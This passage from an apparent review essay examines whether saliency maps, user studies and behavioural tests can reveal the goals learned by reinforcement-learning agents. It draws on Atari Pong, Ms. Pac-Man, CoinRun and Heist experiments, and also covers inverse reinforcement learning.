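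SARFA was generally the best method for explaining an agent's choice of action. None of the SARFA maps Huber and colleagues examined highlighted the score, while the other methods' maps regularly did. In their agents, the score apparently helped to estimate the value of a state without affecting which action was best. In contrast, false scores changed how the Amidar agent played. Atrey and colleagues did not use SARFA, but a SARFA map of that agent should therefore highlight the score in at least some states.

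## Pong agents under changed rewards and changed opponents

Atrey and colleagues changed the game but not the agents. Beylier and colleagues instead changed the rewards agents received during training, using three versions of Pong that look almost the same. If agents trained on different rewards have different saliency maps, and agents trained on the same reward have similar ones, then the maps contain some information about the agents' goals.

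### Turning maps into numbers

To compare 150 agents, Beylier and colleagues sum the saliency in each agent's maps to get one number per object. They call the list of numbers an attention profile, although the agents have no attention module.

They start with 50 frames in which every object is visible and none overlap, and label the pixels that belong to each object. Then they apply layer-wise relevance propagation twice. The first pass goes from the network's output to its last hidden layer, and they keep the units that account for 90% of the relevance there. The second pass goes from each of those units back to the pixels. Object j's score is

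h(j) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) · Rⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾(x)

Here N is the number of frames, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k to the output on frame x, and Rⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾(x) is the part of unit k's relevance that is assigned to object j. Suppose two units have relevance 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball receives half of the first unit's relevance and a fifth of the second's. The ball's score on that frame is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38.

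Repeating the calculation on the same frames throughout training gives an attention trajectory. In Breakout, sampling new frames for each measurement instead gave much the same final profiles.

The rule used to compute the Pong profiles discards negative contributions, so an object that the agent chases and one that it avoids could get the same score. Each agent also has only one reported profile, taken from a layer that feeds both the actor and the critic, so it is hard to tell what guides the agent's moves from what helps predict its reward.

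An object's size also affects its saliency. Doubling the size of the ball but not the paddles gave the ball a much larger share of the saliency, even in untrained networks. Comparing one object's score between two groups of agents is therefore safer than comparing a large object with a small one in the same profile.

### Three versions of Pong

In each version, the agent plays against a built-in opponent whose paddle always moves to the height of ball 1.

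| Version | Reward from ball 1 | Reward from ball 2 | Ball 2 at the opponent's paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 for scoring, −1 for missing it | no second ball | – |
| Distractor | as in Baseline | none | bounces off |
| Dual | as in Baseline | +1 for hitting it, −1 for missing it | passes through |

The two balls start in the middle of the screen and move towards the same side, one upwards and one downwards, so the agent has to choose which to hit first.

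Beylier and colleagues trained the agents with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and followed ten agents per version through training. In all three versions, saliency was at first mostly on the displayed scores. It then moved to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and finally to the agent's own paddle, which gained saliency at about the time the agents began to play better.

By the end of training, Baseline and Distractor agents had most of their ball saliency on ball 1, while Dual agents had more on ball 2. This fits the rewards, since hitting ball 2 in the Dual version earns a reward immediately, whereas hitting ball 1 earns one only if the ball then gets past the opponent.

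The researchers compared 50 Distractor agents with 50 Dual agents by measuring the distance between every pair of profiles and ranking the distances. The statistic R is 0 if pairs from different versions are no farther apart than pairs from the same version, and 1 if they are always farther apart. R was 0.97, with a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with the 99 random reshuffles they used. Because R depends only on ranks, it shows that the two groups hardly overlap but not how large the difference is.

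Ball 2 passes through the opponent's paddle only in the Dual version, so these two versions differ in how the ball moves as well as in reward. The difference in movement could explain some of the difference in saliency, but probably not all of it, since an agent that earns nothing from ball 2 has little reason to prefer it however it moves. A Distractor version in which ball 2 also passed through the paddle would isolate the effect of the reward.

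### Hitting the worthless ball

The profiles of the Distractor agents also showed some saliency on ball 2, even at the end of training. The reward doesn't explain this, since ball 2 earned them nothing.

To test whether this affected play, Beylier and colleagues put 20 trained agents from each version through 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often hit the ball with the most saliency in their profiles. Distractor agents usually chose ball 1 but sometimes chose ball 2, consistent with their remaining saliency on it. The researchers regard this as an unintended strategy. The trials are good evidence that the saliency on ball 2 was not just an artefact of the maps.

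These results are weaker evidence about why the agents hit ball 2. A Distractor agent might have learned to go for balls in general, which would be a proxy goal. Or it might be trying to hit ball 1 and mistaking ball 2 for it. Ball 1 is white and ball 2 is yellow, but the agents see the game in greyscale, and the standard conversion makes the balls nearly the same shade (236 and about 226 on a scale from 0 to 255). The agent may therefore have to tell them apart partly by which one the opponent is following. Either explanation would account for saliency on ball 2 and some hits. Repeating the experiment with one dark ball and one light ball would help decide between the two explanations.

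To check whether colour mattered, the researchers trained 20 more agents per version with the two colours exchanged. Distractor agents still had more saliency on ball 1 and Dual agents on ball 2, so they weren't just drawn to the slightly brighter ball. The paper says the swap also left the agents' choices unchanged, but the appendix it cites for this shows only profiles.

The preference for one ball or the other also appeared with gradient, smoothed-gradient and perturbation maps, though less distinctly. These methods put more than 60% of the saliency on the background and gave the agent's displayed score more saliency than layer-wise relevance propagation did. The researchers suggest that saliency from the paddle may spill over onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. The same effect could explain saliency on score displays in other studies' maps.

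### Different profiles from the same reward

Saliency profiles can differ even between agents trained on the same reward. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on ordinary Breakout with four algorithms. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn action-values, had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO.

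When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the score and the wall had no measurable effect on any of them. The profiles had correctly indicated which agents depended on how the bricks looked. But all the agents had trained on the same reward, so this is evidence that they relied on different cues rather than that they had different goals.

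A later revision of the paper traces part of the difference to the replay buffer, the store of past experience that DQN learns from. Larger buffers raised the share of saliency on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, and agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. A setting unrelated to the reward can therefore greatly change a saliency profile.

The researchers trained agents to control a simulated human arm that had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. The agents received images and proprioception (information about the arm's own joints and forces). If the buttons stay in the same places, seeing them is redundant, because an agent can learn where to move the arm without looking at them. Agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 cm had significantly more saliency on the buttons than agents trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009, ten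 agents per group).

The researchers suggest that the agents with fixed buttons had overfitted to proprioception. However, the agents with moving buttons scored only −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so their profiles may partly reflect a failure to master the task. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was inconclusive. Moving the buttons in front of an agent trained with fixed ones would be a more direct test of overfitting.

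### The opponent as a stand-in for the ball

In Atari Pong, the opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents learn to exploit this. Greydanus and colleagues had earlier suspected their Pong agent of overfitting to its opponent but had no test that isolated the opponent.

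Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions in every tenth frame. The correlation between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle was 0.996. A linear prediction of the ball's height from the paddle's therefore has a typical error of √(1 − 0.996²), or about 0.09 standard deviations. If the ball's height is spread evenly over 156 pixels, that is about 4 pixels, and the agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall. An agent that keeps level with the opponent will therefore usually be in the right place to return the ball.

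This was not obvious from saliency maps of ordinary PPO and DQN agents, which highlighted the agent's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, the three things a person would watch. Someone looking at the maps could easily suppose that the opponent's paddle was highlighted because the agent was aiming its shots past it.

The researchers noticed the problem in a different kind of agent, which they call a SCoBot (successive concept bottleneck agent). It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and a small network learns to choose actions from these relations. After training, the researchers convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about named quantities.

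In the paper's example Pong frame, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The paper suggests that the agent relies on this distance because the ball flickers on the screen and is therefore a less reliable signal.

The tree is the agent's policy, so the path through it shows exactly why the agent made that move. The path also shows a relation between two objects, whereas a saliency map or an attention profile could only mark both paddles. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles may hide relations such as distances. But the tree describes only the SCoBot, so a separate test was needed to find out whether the image-based agents relied on the opponent in the same way.

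### Hiding and freezing the opponent

For this test, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing as usual. The table gives average scores, where 21 is a perfect win and a random agent scores −20.7.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Image-based, trained with PPO | 16.4 | random level |
| SCoBot with all objects | 17.2 | random level |
| SCoBot without the opponent in its inputs | 17.5 | still able to play |

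When the opponent was hidden, the first two agents went from winning comfortably to losing almost every point, and DQN agents' scores fell similarly. The third agent had never received the opponent's position, so hiding the opponent changed nothing for it, and its success doesn't show that it is unusually robust. But its success shows that an agent can win at Pong using only information about the ball and its own paddle. The game is therefore still playable with an invisible opponent, and the other agents failed because of what they had learned.

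An agent might also fail just because it has never seen a screen with a paddle missing. A second altered game, LazyEnemy, deals with this by keeping the opponent visible (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). A program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the game's memory. While the ball is moving towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value, so the opponent stands still after each return. The agent's task is no harder than before, but the opponent's height no longer shows where the ball is going. Blüml and colleagues report that this change also lowers scores.

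LazyEnemy belongs to a collection of more than 224 alterations to 33 Atari games, most of which are meant to make the game easier or keep it about as hard. Blüml and colleagues argue that failure on an easier game is better evidence of a shortcut than failure on a harder one, which might only show that an agent adapts poorly. They compared people and agents on 15 games, each with one alteration. People who had practised the ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes did clearly better on 13 of the altered versions. IMPALA, the most robust of the image-based methods, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

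These results show that agents often depend on details of the training game, but most of the results don't show which details. An agent could fail on an easier game simply because the screen looks unfamiliar. The Pong result is more specific because the researchers identified one cue beforehand and then removed it or made it misleading.

Even so, it doesn't establish that the image-based agents ignored the ball. An agent that used the opponent to judge the ball's height and the ball itself to time and aim its shots would also fail without the opponent. Hiding only the ball would show how much it matters. Delfosse and colleagues say their results cast doubt on whether saliency maps are faithful to the network. But if these agents used both objects, the maps correctly highlighted both, and the mistake was to assume that an agent has a sensible strategy if its map highlights the opponent.

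Delfosse and colleagues call the problem goal misalignment, but it is also unclear whether these agents had a wrong goal or only relied on a wrong cue. An agent that fails to return the ball when the opponent is invisible may still have the goal of returning it but be unable to locate it without seeing the opponent. Recording where the agent moves when the opponent is frozen could provide better evidence, since the score alone doesn't distinguish pursuit of a proxy goal from confused play. If the agent steadily lined itself up with the motionless paddle while the ball went past, it would be pursuing "keep level with the opponent" as a proxy goal.

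### A changed reward as a control

Beylier and colleagues can link a difference between profiles to the reward because the Distractor and Dual agents had the same algorithm, network and saliency method, and averaging over 50 agents per version evens out chance differences between training runs. The main uncontrolled difference is how ball 2 moved. Delfosse and colleagues presented their maps without such a comparison. A saliency map could highlight the opponent whether the agent aims past it or copies it, so a single map is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

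Delfosse and colleagues did change the reward in a separate experiment, by giving a SCoBot extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. This is slightly surprising, because an agent that kept level with the opponent would have earned nearly all of the extra reward too. The researchers think the extra reward gave the agents a clearer incentive to focus on the ball. Winning shots also came about 2.7 times as often early in training, so the agents had more successes to learn from.

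Comparison agents could also make a single agent's profile more informative. The Distractor and Dual profiles hardly overlap, so someone could probably tell from a new agent's profile which of the two versions it had trained on. They would first have to train agents on each candidate reward in the same game with the same algorithm, because a different algorithm or replay buffer could shift the profile as much as a different reward does.

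This approach works for the two balls because rewarding one ball leads to different training than rewarding the other. It would not have worked for CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, because rewarding the coin and rewarding the end would have produced identical comparison agents with identical profiles. Moving the coin during training would separate the two rewards, but it would also change what the agents learn.

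## Whether people can name a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal

Beylier and colleagues used statistics to compare the saliency of agents trained on different rewards. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) also trained agents on different rewards, but showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked them to name each agent's goal. (XRL is short for explainable reinforcement learning.) With saliency maps, people did no better than chance.

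### One game, four rewards

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze as ghosts chase her. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and she can then eat them too. Towers and colleagues trained four deep Q-networks, each on a different reward.

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost |
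| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

They included the last goal to see whether people can recognise behaviour that no human player would choose.

The researchers took 20 frames, five for each goal, and explained what each of the four agents would do in every frame. Because every frame appeared with every goal, people could not tell the goal from the frame alone, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

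The study tested four kinds of explanation: a video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training, a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps, a sentence describing its next action, and a SARFA saliency map, which highlights whatever favours the chosen action over the others.

The participants, recruited online, answered four questions for each kind of explanation and rated their confidence in each answer. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident". The last column is the average rating of how well the explanation helped people understand the goal.

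| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar past play | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

If the 400 answers per explanation are independent, guessing would score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of such studies. The results for the saliency map and the next action both fall in this range. A study of this size would probably have detected a true accuracy of 31% or more.

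The average score was near 25%, and the individual scores suggest that not even a few people read the maps well. If all 100 people had guessed, about 68 would have answered at least one of the four saliency questions correctly, and about five would have answered three or four correctly. The actual numbers were 67 and five.

Participants shown the reward forecast did better than guessing mainly because of one goal. They identified the agent trained to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because only its expected rewards were negative, and averaged about 30% on the other three goals. Those shown the next-action description did best at identifying the survival agent, at 46.5%, but they chose "survive" for 144 of their 400 answers. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that an agent was trying to survive or eat dots.

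Even with the video, people were wrong almost half the time. They correctly identified the agent that hunted pills and ghosts in 69.3% of cases, but 46 mistook the dot-eating agent for it and 41 recognised the dot-eating agent. Only 45 of 100 answers correctly identified the agent that was trying to lose a life.

### Misreading or guessing

For every goal, the most common answer from people shown saliency maps was wrong. They most often mistook the dot-eating agent and the survival agent for the pill-and-ghost agent, the pill-and-ghost agent for the survival agent, and the agent trying to lose a life for the dot-eating agent.

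Towers and colleagues' explanation is that the features people expect to matter for a goal differ from the ones the network uses. Someone who expects an agent that eats dots to depend on dots will keep choosing the wrong goal if the network depends on something else. This is plausible, because an agent trying to die needs to know where the ghosts are just as much as one trying to survive.

However, the pattern is weaker evidence of consistent misreading than it looks. If everyone had guessed, there would have been about a one in three chance that the correct answer was not the most common for any of the four goals (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). In the clearest confusion, people chose "eat dots" in 37 of 100 answers about the agent trying to lose a life. Guessing would produce a count that high in at least one of the 16 combinations of true and chosen goal about one time in 12. Consistent misreading should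 also have pushed accuracy well below 25%. I think it is at least as likely that people learned very little from the maps.

### Confidence without accuracy

People were confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, and 45 of those 188 were right. For answers about the video, accuracy rose from 31% when people were "unconfident" to 60% when they were "very confident". For the saliency maps, "very confident" answers were right only 24% of the time.

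The overall ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy, and ranking the explanations by ratings alone would have given the wrong order. People rated the next-action description almost as highly as the video for understanding, though their accuracy with it was 24 percentage points lower. The reward forecast got the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for this reason that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation as well as how much they like it. Many researchers don't test explanations on people at all. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

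Some of the errors may have come from carelessness or confusion. The survey had no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions, and several participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing. People who took longer overall tended to score higher (r = 0.325). Towers and colleagues call this correlation weak, but with 100 people it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the same people got 53% right with the video, so inattention can't explain why they scored so much lower with the saliency maps.

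### Saliency added to clips of play

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents and showed people saliency maps and video of them together. One learned from the ordinary game score, one earned reward only for energy pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

The researchers recruited 133 people and showed them five short clips of each agent. Some saw random moments, and others saw moments an algorithm chose because the agent's best action was worth much more than its second-best. Half of each group saw the clips with a green saliency overlay computed with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

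Participants picked up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. The table shows their average scores against an answer key two of the researchers had written beforehand.

| Clips | Without saliency | With saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 2.55 |

The choice of clips had a large effect on people's scores. Adding saliency maps made almost no difference when the clips showed important moments, and with random clips, people who saw the maps scored lower than people who didn't. The researchers tested only whether the maps helped (p = 0.965 for random clips). Testing for harm instead would give a p-value of about 0.035, but this is only weak evidence of harm because they hadn't predicted it.

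Saliency did better when people described the agents' strategies in their own words. Among those who saw important moments, it raised the average score from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from people noticing that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man. This observation earned a point for all three agents, so participants could get it without being able to tell the agents' goals apart. Huber and colleagues conclude that saliency helped people see what information an agent used, and that well-chosen clips helped them identify its goal.

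They also suggest that the agents may not have paid direct attention to the objects they were pursuing. If so, even a skilled reader could not have identified the goals from the maps. This could also be true of Towers and colleagues' agents, and it would explain the low accuracy without assuming that anyone misread the maps. The CoinRun agent is consistent with this explanation, since its tendency to go right did not correspond to any particular pixels.

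People may also need some training to interpret saliency. In pilot studies, some participants thought an agent was good if its saliency was widely spread, because it seemed to be considering more information, but the agent had not yet learned which information mattered. In the main study, people with AI experience seemed to benefit more from saliency when choosing the better of two agents, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

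### A saliency map for each kind of reward

The nearest thing to a user test of value maps is older still. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four areas at each decision. They divided its reward into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones, and trained a separate network to forecast each type. The agent chose the action with the highest total:

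Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where c is a type of reward. A bar chart showed the forecasts Q_c for each action. The researchers also made saliency maps for each forecast by changing an object, for example from friend to enemy, and recording how much the forecast changed. A map could therefore show which objects affected the damage that the agent expected to its friends, whereas a map of an ordinary critic combines all types of reward.

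The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted what the agent would attack and then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, the benefit was significant for people who had seen the bars (p = 0.012) but only marginally so for those who had seen the maps (p = 0.086).

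People who saw the bars seem to have learned more about the agent's objective. Of the 46 people who said that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen the bars. All eight who noticed what the researchers call its "paranoia" had also seen them. The agent forecast large penalties for harming its friends even when it was attacking enemies, although it seemed never to attack a friend if it had another option. It had sometimes acted at random during training, and its forecasts still included the possibility of random attacks on friends.

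The maps' advantage was less clear. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen maps. About half of all participants had seen them, so this could easily be due to chance.

Neither explanation consistently helped people predict the next attack. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that seeing both explanations placed a disproportionately high mental load on participants. People who saw both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

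Iyer and colleagues had also asked people to predict Pac-Man's next move, using maps made by masking objects. Huber and colleagues say neither study found that saliency maps clearly helped people predict actions. Maps had seemed more useful in Greydanus and colleagues' survey about hint pixels, but the students surveyed only had to notice saliency in a suspicious place.

### Other questions about goals, up to 2026

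Two other studies asked people about agents' priorities without using saliency maps. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) asked participants which of two things an agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) showed people altered frames that would make a Pac-Man agent choose a different action, and asked which sources of reward mattered most to it. Towers and colleagues see poor accuracy despite high confidence in both studies, as in their own.

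Recent user studies have mostly measured things other than whether people can name an agent's goal. *ReShap* (2026) asked people to predict an Atari agent's next action from a simplified version of its policy, and to rate their trust in it. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports an average rating of 4.63 out of 5 for how well its explanations of individual situations helped people understand what agents were doing. Towers and colleagues' results suggest that such a rating is weak evidence of whether people could name the agents' goals. No study from 2026 seems to have repeated their test, with saliency maps or any other kind of explanation.

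People can also misjudge an agent's goal by watching it. *Grounding Insight* (2026) examined 816 statements by people who had watched agents learn. These observers often mistook exploration for randomness or a lack of goals, and tended to treat visible success as proof of learning. The agents were still in training, so the findings may not apply to fully trained ones.

### What a fairer test of value maps would need

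Towers and colleagues' result is good evidence that lay people can't identify an agent's goal from a SARFA map of one frame. It is much weaker evidence about saliency maps in general. Saulières classes saliency maps as explanations of single actions, and SARFA is designed to explain only the next action. The agents had no separate critic, and nobody saw a map of a value function.

The task was somewhat like what researchers do, though. Beylier and colleagues point out that researchers usually make saliency maps of a few frames from a single agent and interpret them by eye. Researchers know more about networks than these participants did, but nobody has tested whether that makes them better at naming goals.

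A fairer test would have to show whether each object raised or lowered the critic's forecast. The rewards for surviving and losing a life illustrate why. If an agent has T steps left before it loses a life, its return is

survive: 0.5(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)
lose a life: −0.5(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Suppose that γ is 0.9 and a nearby ghost reduces T from 20 to 5 for both agents. The ghost lowers the surviving agent's value from 4.39 to 2.05 and raises the other agent's value from −4.39 to −2.05. A map without signs would be equally bright over the ghost in both cases. A signed map would show −2.34 for the surviving agent and +2.34 for the other, so someone could tell them apart. The value alone would also distinguish them, since it is always positive for the surviving agent and always negative for the other.

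Participants would also need to see several frames, including some where the candidate goals lead to different predictions. When dots and energy pills are close together in a frame, it is hard to tell which of them a critic is responding to. It would also help to first show participants example maps of agents with known goals.

The test would also need comparison groups. One group would see only video of the agent, others would see the same video with an actor map, a critic map or both, and another would see it with a map from a different agent. If this last group did as well as people shown the correct map, any improvement over video alone could not have come from information in the map about that agent.

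Finally, the researchers would have to establish what each agent had learned. Towers and colleagues marked an answer correct if it matched the training reward, but an agent may have learned a proxy goal instead. They also noticed that their agents sometimes performed poorly at their assigned goals, and suggested training for 200 million steps instead of 10 million. Longer training might make the agents more competent, but ruling out a proxy goal would require behavioural tests. The actor and critic might also need separate answers, as they would for the CoinRun agent.

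## What maps and behaviour each allow one to infer

Researchers have to infer an agent's learned goal from its behaviour or from its network's computations. Each kind of evidence is consistent with several goals, but the two sets of goals can differ.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Infinitely many reward functions may explain the same behaviour, and in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish three reasons for this. They consider two of them superficial and call them representational. The first is that a reward that is equal everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits anything the agent does. The second is that rescaling a reward from R to αR + c, with α above 0, never changes which behaviour is best. For example,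 rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

The third reason, which they call experimental, is more serious. Two substantively different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal in the one environment where someone watched the agent. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward that the agent picks up whenever a shortest path to x runs through y.

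Moving the walls distinguishes between these explanations. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which gives a rough value for y. Suppose the agent stays where it arrives, collects that square's reward at every step, and has a discount factor of 0.8. Then x is worth 0.8¹¹R(x)/(1 − 0.8) and y is worth 0.8⁴R(y)/(1 − 0.8). If the agent prefers y, R(y) must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of R(x).

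An experimenter who could build any environment would need few experiments to infer an agent's rewards. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the best state by giving the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates with each experiment. It finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 100 states, finding each state's reward to within 1% of the reward range takes about 21 experiments, seven for each stage.

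In practice, experimenters can usually change only a few features of an environment, such as the walls, or the position of the coin in CoinRun. But the proofs assume that the agent acts optimally for the same reward in every environment, and a trained network may not. The CoinRun agent may leave a coin behind because it can't recognise one on that side of the screen. An experimenter who assumed optimal behaviour would conclude that the agent is indifferent to coins.

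### Agents and devices

A system may also have no goal worth inferring. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, therefore compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a fixed table that gives a move for each combination of its last move and the kind of square ahead. An "agent" heads for some goal, with occasional errors. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

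P(agent | path) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device)

where p_agent averages the probability of the path over all candidate goals and p_device averages it over all tables.

To get the probability of a path for a given goal, Orseau and colleagues average over every possible error rate. When there are four possible moves and exactly one is best at each step, the result is

p(path | goal) = (1/3)^(T−k) / [(T + 1) · C(T, k)]

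Here T is the number of steps, k is how many of them were the best move for that goal, and C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps from T.

Suppose a mouse walks six steps along a corridor that leads to both the cheese and the corner. All six steps are best for either goal, so both get a probability of 1/7 and the path is no evidence of which one the mouse wants. If the mouse then takes one step towards the corner and away from the cheese, the corner explains the path 21 times better. After four such steps, it explains the path about 17,000 times better. Records of an agent's behaviour are therefore especially useful where the routes to two goals divide.

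Langosco and colleagues used this method to check their definition of goal misgeneralization on the artificial grid paths mentioned earlier. They treated every accessible square as a candidate goal. In the table, a lower score means a better explanation.

| Path | Score as agent | Score as device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
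| Straight to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The scores are negative natural logarithms of the average probabilities. They separate goal-directed paths from an incompetent one, but the misgeneralizing path and the correct one both get 0.9999. Telling those two apart requires the probability of each goal given the path, which is proportional to p(path | goal) times the goal's prior probability. Langosco and colleagues give this formula but report only the comparison between agents and devices.

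The method can identify only goals on its list of candidates. If every candidate is a square, the list doesn't include "go right", and the method would have to pick some square near the right-hand edge instead. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to switch goals partway along a path, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. That could fit the mouse that sometimes leaves its route to the corner for the cheese, though under this model the mouse would be switching between the two goals rather than weighing both.

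An agent in this sense also doesn't need an internal representation of a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without searching ahead. "It wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than a list of its weights.

### Three critics that agree in training

Inspecting a network can distinguish between explanations that fit its training outputs equally well. Suppose a coin (c) and a wall (w) always appear together, and consider three critics.

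| Critic | Both in view | Attribution to coin | Attribution to wall | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + 0.4w | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 + 0.2c + 0.2w | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 + 0.5c − 0.1w | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

All three critics estimate 0.5 when neither object is in view, so they agree on every training frame. A signed saliency map of one ordinary frame distinguishes them. Gradients, object masking and integrated gradients with an empty frame as the baseline all give the same attributions here, because each critic is a weighted sum. Testing the critics on a frame with a coin but no wall also distinguishes them, since their estimates are then 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0.

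These two approaches are more similar than they appear. To measure the wall's effect, object masking paints over the wall and runs the critic on a frame that contains only the coin. The critic outputs 0.5, 0.7 or 1.0 for that frame, and this value is subtracted from 0.9. In a behavioural test, the game draws the coin somewhere new, whereas masking leaves a patch of background in an old frame.

The subtraction can hide information. For the earlier critic that needs only one of the two objects, a map made by masking them one at a time is blank. Yet the critic forecasts 0.9 when only the coin is visible and 0.5 when the frame is empty, so the coin can raise the forecast. A researcher could see this by also masking both objects together and keeping the forecasts themselves, not just the differences.

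These results would also predict an agent's behaviour if it chose the moves with the highest forecast. With the coin to the left and the wall to the right, it would go to the wall if its critic ignored coins, go to the coin if its critic lowered its forecast for walls, and have no preference if its critic weighed both equally. An actor-critic agent doesn't choose its moves this way, and the actor in CoinRun ran straight past the place its critic rated most highly.

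### A key on the way to a chest

Even a perfect critic's saliency map does not distinguish an agent's goals from the means of reaching them. Suppose that an agent gets a reward of 1 for opening a chest, can open it five steps after picking up a key, and has a discount factor of 0.9. The key then adds 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, to the critic's value estimate, although picking it up gives no reward. If the agent instead got a reward of 0.59 for picking up the key and nothing for opening the chest, the key would add the same amount and be equally bright in the map.

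Other frames separate the two critics. The table shows how much a key within reach adds to each forecast.

| Frame | Reward for the chest | Reward for the key |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one chest | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| One key, no chest | 0 | 0.59 |
| One key, one chest, another key already in hand | 0 | 0.59 |

The map's response to the chest could also help, because masking the chest would lower the forecast only for the critic whose reward comes from the chest. But this requires the critic to track chests, which it may not learn to do if every key in training leads to one.

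The agent that collected more keys than it needed in Langosco and colleagues' modified Heist had trained under roughly that condition. Its training levels had more chests than keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests it could open. A critic could have predicted its reward quite well by looking mainly at keys. The discount factor was also 0.999, so a key five steps before a chest would have been worth 0.995 times as much as the chest.

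The evidence that this agent pursued keys comes from its behaviour, since Langosco and colleagues made no maps of it. The agent gathered the surplus keys before opening the last chests. A detour of 50 steps would reduce the discounted reward still to come by only about 5%, but an agent that sought only chests would have no reason to make it. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to seek keys partly because keys gave it more frequent feedback than chests did.

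Judged by its behaviour, the agent had come to pursue keys as an end. Its critic may still have been predicting reward from chests, and a bright key on the critic's saliency map would have been consistent with it predicting reward either from the keys themselves or from the chests they open.

### Maps of a learned reward function

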